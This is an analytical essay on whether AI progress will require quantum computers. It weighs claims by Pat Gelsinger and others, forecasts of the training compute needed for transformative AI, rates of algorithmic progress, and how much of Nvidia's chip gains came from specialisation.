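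The passages contain three different claims: that quantum computing will be mainstream in about two years, that a quantum breakthrough could burst the AI bubble, and that GPUs will begin to lose ground by 2030. The sentence about GPUs doesn't mention what will displace them. The Quantum Insider's *Google and Intel Veterans Make Bullish Bets on Quantum's Near-Term Payoff* (2025) described quantum systems as "playing a role in that shift". Other outlets reported much stronger predictions than GPUs beginning to lose ground. In Zuhair's headline, Gelsinger predicted that GPUs "Won't Survive the Decade", and according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bubble 'Set to Pop'* (2025), he said that quantum computing would make GPU-based AI obsolete.

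Gelsinger has a financial interest in the matter. In March 2025 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Playground Global, whose announcement called PsiQuantum, one of its investments, "a standout". PsiQuantum is trying to build a million-qubit quantum computer and was then raising at least $750 million, according to Reuters' *Ex-Intel CEO Gelsinger joins venture capital firm Playground Global* (2025). The firm also backs other possible successors to today's chips, including Snowcap Compute, which is developing superconducting switches to replace silicon ones. Snowcap claims that its switches are 10 times as fast as conventional transistors and 25 times as power-efficient, according to PC Gamer's *Former CEO Pat Gelsinger reveals he was not given the opportunity*. Another of the firm's investments could therefore replace GPUs without quantum computing.

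Gelsinger explained the idea at more length in More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*. He described a future "trinity of computing" in which CPUs run programs full of branches, AI chips handle calculations on large amounts of data, and quantum computers take on problems that no other machine can solve in a reasonable time. AI training consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, so in this scheme it stays on AI chips. Gelsinger's example of what quantum computers will add was "quadratic functions that were uncomputable before", which is probably a slip, because ordinary computers routinely solve problems whose computing time grows with the square of their size and struggle with those whose computing time grows exponentially.

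In the same interview, Gelsinger denied that Moore's law was dead. He said it had paused because transistors had stopped getting cheaper. Another Playground company, xLight, is building a more powerful light source for printing chips, and Gelsinger bet the interviewer, Ian Cutress, that within a decade factories would be using wavelengths shorter than today's 13.5 nanometres. Cutress, who has a background in materials science, took the bet.

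In August 2026, Gelsinger told a conference that producing intelligence needed to become roughly 10,000 times better for the economics to work. *Gelsinger says AI economics still fail* (Peddie, 2026) reports that he expected this to come from many improvements in chips, memory, networks, power systems and data centres, and doesn't mention quantum computing. These later remarks are closer to the case for ordinary chips than to the case against them.

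### Essays that look beyond silicon

The blogger jacwands (2025) argues more directly that quantum computers are needed, in *Without Quantum, We Can't Physically Scale*. Most of the essay is about the limits of ordinary chips. Transistor density now rises by less than 10% a year, cooling systems can hardly remove more heat, and each new generation of factories costs far more than the last. In large clusters, moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. GPT-4 took 10 to 20 gigawatt-hours to train, and jacwands warned that its successors would need several times more unless the design of computers changed.

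Larger training runs did need more energy, and developers supplied it. Training Grok 4 on ordinary chips took about 310 gigawatt-hours, at least fifteen times as much as training GPT-4. Rising energy use is a drawback, but it isn't evidence that growth has reached a physical limit.

The case for quantum computers is much weaker. jacwands writes that qubits "can process many states simultaneously" and that one quantum operation can replace billions of ordinary ones, which would save energy and cooling water. This argument relies on the mistaken idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, and jacwands doesn't name an algorithm that would speed up AI training. The essay's conclusion is also weaker than its title: quantum computers will complement ordinary ones, and developers should meanwhile turn to smaller models on specialised hardware. jacwands adds that even a perfect quantum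 computer could not make up for a shortage of human-written text.

The investor Ian Foley made a similar case in *Beyond Silicon*, a guest article for The Quantum Insider. Foley writes that silicon is "running out of road" and that AI has relied on brute force. Foley accepts that AI companies need bigger data centres for now, but expects a later mixture of AI, quantum computing and biocomputing, which uses living neurons to compute and DNA to store data. Foley lists simulating molecules, discovering materials and cryptography as tasks for quantum computers, but not training AI. Quantum computers could be very useful for those three tasks without adding to the growth of training compute.

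*How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, is more cautious. It predicts that quantum computers will work alongside existing AI systems, and says they might eventually reduce the energy some AI work takes, though nobody has demonstrated this at scale. Quantum machine learning, which runs learning algorithms on a quantum computer, has three problems. Moving large amounts of ordinary data into and out of qubits is slow, which is a difficulty for models that learn from trillions of words. Researchers have struggled to beat the best ordinary algorithms. They also don't know how many qubits a useful system would need or how long those qubits would have to stay stable, which makes such a system hard to plan. The article reports that, for these reasons, experts do not expect widespread commercial use within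 ten years.

The same article describes tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that AI developers can already use. Physicists invented it to simulate quantum systems by replacing one huge table of numbers with several small linked ones, and it can also compress language models. Some research found that it cut memory and computing needs by a factor of 10 to 100, often with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. The technique runs entirely on ordinary chips, so it lets them do more and delays any need to replace them.

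### Four premises

The claim that AI will need quantum computers combines four premises:

1. Growth in compute from ordinary chips will stall.
2. The outcomes people want from AI need more compute than ordinary chips will have supplied.
3. Quantum computers can speed up the calculations that AI training uses.
4. Quantum computers able to do this will arrive in time.

| | Ordinary chips stall | Outcomes need more | Quantum speeds up training | Arrives in time |
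|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Argues, if AI earns too little | Thinks it possible | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Constantin | Argues | Unsure | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Argue | Argue | See no real successor to transistors | Reject, up to 2043 |
| Gelsinger, in 2026 | Rejects | Rejects | Leaves training to AI chips | Asserts |
| jacwands | Argues | Assumes, then doubts | Assumes | Leaves open |
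| Foley | Asserts | Assumes | Does not claim | Gives no date |

Writers who expect a slowdown that quantum computers won't reverse accept the first two premises, at least as a serious possibility, but reject one of the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do so openly. Nesov does so implicitly, because a forecast to 2050 based on the price of ordinary chips assumes that no quantum computer will speed up training before then. Nearly all of the argument in the essays favouring quantum computers concerns the slowdown, a premise these pessimists share.

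The arguments that ordinary chips will fall short mostly concern silicon transistors. The computer architect John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, showed that the time between chip generations is getting longer and that AI's demand for computation grows about twice as fast as GPUs improve. But optical chips, Snowcap's superconducting switches and chips modelled on the brain also compute with ordinary bits. Any of these could replace silicon if it stops improving, so anyone arguing for quantum computers has to explain why none of them will.

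Whether a quantum computer would help also depends on why compute growth stalls. If transistors stop improving, a faster kind of machine would help. If investors refuse to pay $770 billion for a training system, as Nesov expects, a quantum computer would have to produce the same result more cheaply, not just faster. Hennessy also raised the possibility that scaling up existing models alone is unlikely to lead to AGI. If so, the extra compute from a quantum computer would not remove the main obstacle.

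A slowdown in ordinary chips helps the case for quantum computers only on timing. If ordinary chips kept up fivefold growth, a quantum computer that arrived in 2045 would be competing with machines trillions of times more powerful than today's. On Nesov's path, growth after 2028 is so slow that developers could still be short of compute when a quantum computer arrived on Huang's two-decade schedule. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Gelsinger's two-year timeline, but it still needs a speedup for AI training, and none of these writers identifies an algorithm that would provide one.

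## How much compute major AI outcomes would need

Published estimates of the training compute needed for transformative AI range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, compute would take almost nineteen years to rise from the lowest estimate to the highest, so whether the limits of ordinary chips matter depends largely on which estimate is used. All are forecasts, and most date from 2020 to 2023.

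### Anchors in biology

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it as a guide. The compute that went into "training" the brain depends on what one counts, so Cotra considered six possibilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the weight each received.

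| Anchor | What sets the compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
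| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. A horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that runs a company might have to wait years. The calculation is

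training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

Cotra assumed the model would use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The number of horizons needed for training depends on the number of parameters, which she put at around 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, her short-horizon median of roughly 10^31 FLOP implies about 3 × 10^13 horizons (10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31). Going from short to medium horizons, or from medium to long, raises the median about 3,000-fold.

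Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Evolution selected some human abilities, such as learning a complicated new skill, by their effects over whole lifetimes, and training might need similarly long horizons. But a model may learn most of what it needs from short tasks. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20. Its excellent short-range fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

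The other anchors also have problems. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor was 10^27, a thousand times more. The range around that median implied a substantial chance that existing AI systems had already used enough compute to be transformative. Since they were not transformative, she put less weight on the lowest values, which raised the median to 10^28. The genome anchor would require researchers to cut the number of parameters more than a million-fold without losing ability, and Cotra doubted that they could do this quickly.

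### Two estimates that build on the anchors

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate nearly all of them. The model takes a compute requirement as an input, with defaults of 10^36 FLOP for full automation using 2022 methods and 10^32 FLOP for 20%. Davidson chose 10^36 to be in line with Cotra's anchors, so it is not independent evidence for them. The model adds a feedback loop in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up the automation of the rest. This moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

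In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supposed that researchers in 2020 suddenly had twelve orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a similar project could have used about 3 × 10^35. He then described what they might build, such as an enormous network trained on a library of video games as well as text, a simulation of evolution, or a network copied from brain scans and then trained to fill in the missing details. If one of these projects would probably work, 3 × 10^35 FLOP is probably enough. Much less might also be enough, because there is no special reason to think that all twelve orders of magnitude would be needed. Kokotajlo's own median estimate in 2021 was 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

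Nobody can run this experiment, so the argument is only as reliable as the reader's guess about the imagined projects. It is still a useful check on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, because anyone who accepts those anchors has to believe that all of the projects would fail.

### Extrapolating from language models

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, started from language models instead of brains. They reasoned that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. They used an existing scaling law to calculate when the difference between a model's writing and a human's would become too small to notice. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how large a model's errors will be from its size and the amount of training text.

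Each token gives a judge a little evidence about who wrote the text. For an ideal judge, the average evidence per token equals the gap between the model's prediction error and the lowest error possible. More compute narrows this gap but never closes it, so a judge who reads enough text will always work out who wrote it. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, so the method multiplies the number of tokens an ideal judge needs by a "slowdown factor".

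Suppose the task is to write a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which turns the method into a forecast, the median slowdown factor is 53. Dividing 5,600 by 53 gives about 106 tokens, which is how much an ideal judge would have to read to become 90% sure. That corresponds to 0.017 units of evidence (natural logarithms of the odds) per token. With the central values of the scaling law that Epoch used, a model reaches this level of evidence per token at about 10^31 FLOP.

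That number depends heavily on the slowdown factor. Under the same scaling law, a tenfold change in the factor changes the required compute by about six and a half orders of magnitude. Epoch AI took the factor from an internal poll, which put it between about 10 and 290 with 70% probability. That range corresponds to more than nine orders of magnitude of compute. The scaling law is also uncertain. *Now this is forecasting*, an explainer on the method, discusses Epoch's later attempt to replicate the law, which found problems.

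The result is also a soft upper bound, not a central estimate, because a model can do a job well without imitating people. A Go program, for example, can play superbly in a style that is clearly not human. Epoch therefore reduced the gap between the requirement and 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original size, so 10^32 became 10^30. With this adjustment, its median date for transformative AI was 2029.

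*A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a forum post about the same approach, gives a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. In the comments on *A compute-based framework*, Barnett gave a personal estimate of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude.

### Converting a requirement into later methods

All of these figures assume the methods of a particular year. Algorithmic progress, which comes from better data as well as better designs and training techniques, lowers them. Forecasters usually keep the requirement fixed and count the improvement as extra compute:

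effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

The summary of Davidson's report published by Open Philanthropy gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software.

If transformative AI would take 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, and better methods cut that requirement to a third each year, the requirement in 2030 would be 10^35 / 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP. Compute growing fivefold a year would take almost seven years to increase by the same factor of about 59,000.

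### How the inputs have fared

The early forecasts' biggest mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts John Crox's 2025 comparison of their inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of compute, and they ignored the lengthening of training runs. They had assumed methods would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch estimated 200%, and this difference explains about three quarters of the gap. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

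Cotra had warned that she had studied this input least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no model can yet do. Her reasoning was sensible, but she should have assumed faster progress than in image recognition.

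By Epoch's figures, better methods alone increased effective compute threefold a year, nearly as much as the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute. This weakens the blogger nostalgebraist's objection that Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, which would be a serious weakness if chips supplied most of the growth in effective compute.

Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, were less accurate than Cotra on most of the inputs that can now be checked against real data. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's numbers.

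| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' $35 million forecast was already too low by 2023. Grok 4 cost about $490 million in 2025, within a factor of about two of Cotra's figure. The superforecasters were closer only on algorithmic progress, and their question was about image recognition, a narrower subject than Cotra's. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050.

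The superforecasters didn't believe the model. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. The survey defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a similar mismatch for Epoch's model, which still implied transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' doubts must therefore have been about how much compute transformative AI would need, or whether compute would be enough at all. The tournament had no question about the compute requirement.

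### Does algorithmic progress depend on scale?

A rate of threefold a year is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year and questions whether they measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes another estimate by putting many tests on a single scale, which lets researchers compare models from different years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho counted better data as well as better algorithms, and included the later stages of training.

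A common way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability and see how much less compute later models used to reach it. This can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies a 240-million-fold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used a similar method and estimated a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such figures may be right about how little compute a company needs to copy an existing ability, but achieving a new ability with little compute could be much harder.

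Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten, although an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

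The researchers then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Here the compute saving grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continued, each tenfold increase in compute would raise the Transformer's advantage about 2.6-fold. Even if the industry invented nothing new, quadrupling its compute every year would then appear to produce 1.8-fold algorithmic progress a year.

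Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain by extrapolating their results to 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. But their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those on LSTMs less than 10^17, so the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better data, which Ho thinks supplied much of the recent gain. In a later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach put progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

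The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to the earlier conversion.

| Yearly improvement | Gain from 2020 to 2030 | A 10^35 FLOP requirement becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra and Davidson) | 14 | 7 × 10^33 |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach, fixed size and data) | 110 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 3-fold (the worked example) | 59,000 | 1.7 × 10^30 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10 billion | 10^25 |

GPT-4's training run in 2022 already used twice the compute in the last row, which is a reason to doubt applying a fast rate for ten years. The dependence on scale also limits how far better methods can replace chips. If many of the gains appear only as runs get larger, a stall in physical compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

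### A faster way to multiply matrices

AI training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a faster method could lower every compute requirement. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, while the textbook method takes about 2n³. Researchers had previously got the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected it to be 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works.

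The theorem doesn't establish whether the new method is faster at the sizes used in training, because the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, not how much work there is at a given size. The largest version of Llama 3.1 uses matrices with a side of 16,384. At that size, n^2.25 is about 2,900 times smaller than 2n³. If the new method takes n^2.25 operations multiplied by a constant larger than 2,900, it would be slower than the textbook method. This is plausible, because earlier record-holding methods have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice.

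Even a small constant wouldn't make training thousands of times faster. At peak speed, an Nvidia H100 multiplies two matrices of this size in about 9 milliseconds, and moving the inputs and the result between the chip and its memory takes about half a millisecond. Even a method that needed no arithmetic would be only about eighteen times as fast on that chip. Methods of this kind also tend to magnify rounding errors, which is a problem when developers already use numbers with very few digits. The result suggests that large algorithmic gains are still possible, but it doesn't yet justify lowering any of the estimates.

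### What models can do at about 10^27 FLOP

The largest training run with a public estimate, GPT-6 Astra's, used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Before any allowance for better methods, that is close to Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, the run is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is seventy times the final lifetime median and more than twice Kokotajlo's 2021 median, but only a fifteenth of the short-horizon median. If methods have improved tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to nearly a hundred times the short-horizon median.

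AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low. The short-horizon anchor is also too low if progress has been as fast as Ho thinks. But models can already do some things that most forecasters expected to take much longer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge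 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Progress on ordinary work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from the same month, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

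GPT-6 Astra's score shows that about 10^27 FLOP of training is enough for roughly a fifth of the freelance projects, given 2026 methods. Fable 5.2 and the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis have no public compute figures, so their results don't show how much training compute is enough. The largest public estimate of training compute only doubled between early 2025 and September 2026, while the top score on the index rose sixteenfold in about a year, which suggests that compute was not the main cause of the improvement.

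Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led a model to a correct answer, probably explains part of this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. Developers have also used more compute to generate answers. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and cost millions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, writing those tokens took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, although reading the agents' messages would add to the total. A developer can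 easily use that much compute on one famous problem, but using it on every task in the economy would take far more chips than training does.

Cotra's biggest uncertainty was how much experience training needs for every piece of feedback. Models that learned mainly from predicting words and from tasks with quick feedback can now do work that takes people hours, which makes it less likely that the answer is a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that a requirement of years is also unlikely because people can split most long projects into parts that take less than a year. Both points count against the 10^38 estimate.

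However, it doesn't rule out a high requirement. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so a model can practise on proofs and get reliable feedback, but many jobs offer no such feedback. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that it tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Longer tasks may also need much more compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post from 2025, fits the rule in its title to published models. By that rule, going from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a working year would require about 2,700 times as much compute, or roughly 3 × 10^30 FLOP. But the fit is loose, and a model's release date predicts the length of the tasks it can do better than its compute does, probably because newer models also have better methods and data.

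The table below converts the main estimates into the compute needed with 2030 methods, at two rates of progress. The first two rows need no conversion, because one describes an existing model and the other follows a trend that already includes better methods. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030. At threefold progress, a run of that size would be enough for the short-horizon anchor, Davidson's 20% automation and the lower part of the direct approach's range. At 1.6-fold progress, it would be enough for only the short-horizon anchor and the bottom of the direct approach's range.

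| Outcome | FLOP as estimated | 2030, at 3-fold a year | 2030, at 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of freelance projects (GPT-6 Astra) | 10^27 | | |
| Tasks that take a person a year (task-length rule) | 3 × 10^30 | | |
| Transformative AI, short horizon (Cotra) | 10^31 | 2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^28 |
| Automating 20% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | 10^32 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Transformative AI, direct approach | 10^30 to 10^35 | 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^33 |
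| Transformative AI, medium horizon (Cotra) | 3 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^32 |
| Kokotajlo's imagined projects | 3 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Automating nearly all cognitive tasks (Davidson) | 10^36 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^34 |
| Transformative AI, long horizon (Cotra) | 10^38 | 2 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^35 |
| Repeating evolution (Cotra) | 10^41 | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^38 |

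## What chip specialisation has delivered and what it has left

The size of the remaining gains from specialisation matters little for reaching 10^28 FLOP, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but a great deal for reaching 10^32 FLOP. At that scale, a hundredfold gain per chip would avoid the need to build a hundred times as many chips.

### Where an accelerator's advantage comes from

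Accelerators first save energy by reducing the work of handling instructions. *[Read Paper] Domain-Specific Hardware* (2020), a reader's notes on a paper by Dally, Turakhia and Han, gives an example in which an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs, used 81 nanojoules, much of it on fetching, decoding and reordering instructions. Suppose, in round numbers, that handling an instruction takes 30 picojoules and that one 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. If each instruction starts a single multiplication, handling the instruction takes 95% of the energy. If it starts the 64 multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, that share falls to 24%. Removing instructions altogether would then save only that 24%, so this source of improvement is soon mostly used up.

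The next saving comes from reusing data. In a systolic array, each multiplier in a grid holds one weight. Numbers enter at one edge and move to the next multiplier on each clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its weight and adds the result to a running total from its neighbour. In a grid of 256 by 256, every number takes part in 256 multiplications after a single fetch. Google's first TPU had a grid of this size and used 8-bit whole numbers. It could run neural networks but not train them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) reports that it was 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors at running them.

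Shorter number formats also help, but they eventually become too coarse. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format therefore gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. Developers still keep the most sensitive parts of training in longer formats.

A chip can also skip multiplications by zero. Dally and colleagues' paper describes storing only the nonzero weights of a network, which made it 30 times smaller. Most networks of the time then fitted into on-chip memory, where reading a number takes about a hundredth of the energy of reading it from off-chip memory. But zeros tend to fall in irregular places, so some multipliers finish early and sit idle. Skipping zeros is harder in training because the weights keep changing. For its newest chip, Nvidia lists a peak of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for running models with zeros skipped,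 and 3.5 × 10^16 for training without skipping.

### Ten years of Nvidia chips

Nvidia's P100 (2016) and Rubin (2026) chips belong to the same line of data-centre GPUs. The P100 figures below come from Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) and the chip's data sheet, and Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. One teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

| | P100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit teraFLOP/s | 5.3 | 33 | 6 |
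| 32-bit teraFLOP/s, without matrix units | 10.6 | 130 | 12 |
| 16-bit teraFLOP/s | 21.2 | 4,000 | 189 |
| Fastest format for training, teraFLOP/s | 21.2 (16-bit) | 35,000 (4-bit) | 1,650 |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 336 billion | 22 |
| Area | 610 mm² | about 1,660 mm² | 2.7 |
| Power | 300 W | about 1,800–2,300 W | 6–8 |

Rubin's transistor count comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Its area and power are less certain. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* describes two main pieces of silicon, each as large as a chip-printing machine can make, about 830 mm². It also gives the power range, which is consistent with Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including everything else in the building.

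The 1,650-fold gain is the product of four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 8.8 | 29% |
| More 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor, mainly from matrix units | 8.6 | 29% |
| Transistor density | 8.1 | 28% |
| Chip area | 2.7 | 14% |

Specialisation thus supplied more than half of the gain, again measured on a logarithmic scale. The P100 had no dedicated matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in its next generation. Calculations that cannot use these units have gained much less. Rubin's ordinary 32-bit circuits are only 12 times as fast as the P100's, although the chip has 22 times as many transistors.

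The effects of number formats and matrix units are hard to separate. On Nvidia's H100, from 2022, 8-bit arithmetic was twice as fast as 16-bit. On Rubin it is 4.4 times as fast, presumably because Nvidia gave less of the chip to 16-bit circuits. If Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic were half as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, as on the H100, the shorter format would account for a factor of 4 and the matrix units for a factor of 19.

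Power has no separate row because it overlaps with the other factors. The chip needed more power to keep so many more transistors busy. Alternatively, the gain is the product of a 6- to 8-fold rise in power and a 215- to 275-fold rise in operations per joule. At a constant 16 bits, operations per joule rose 25- to 31-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year.

Even a 1,650-fold gain, which took ten years, covers only 4.6 years of fivefold annual growth, and it would be hard to repeat. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its 350-watt version reached 756 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, according to *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*. That is 6.8 times the P100's speed per transistor. Rubin, four years later, is only 26% faster per transistor than the H100 at 16 bits. At 8 bits, speed per transistor rose about 2.8-fold over the same period, so designers were still finding improvements,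 but in shorter formats. After 4 bits, designers can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. If each halving doubled the speed, as going from 8 bits to 4 does on Rubin, the total gain would be fourfold, and models might not learn at all with such coarse arithmetic.

### The accelerator wall

In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff at Princeton asked how far specialisation could continue once transistors stopped improving. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to predict how fast a chip should be, given the number, speed and energy use of its transistors. They divided the actual speed gain between two chips by the predicted gain and called the result the chip specialisation return. It measures how much better designers have become at using the same transistors. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and its transistors alone should have made it five times as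 fast, the return is 2.

The study covered four uses of specialised chips. Its neural networks recognised images and ran on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Use | Gain in speed | Part due to specialisation | Projected further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | about 600 | about 2 | 2–20 |
| Graphics on GPUs | up to 16 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5 |
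| Video-decoding chips | 64 | none in the fastest | 3–130 |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | up to 24 | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4 |

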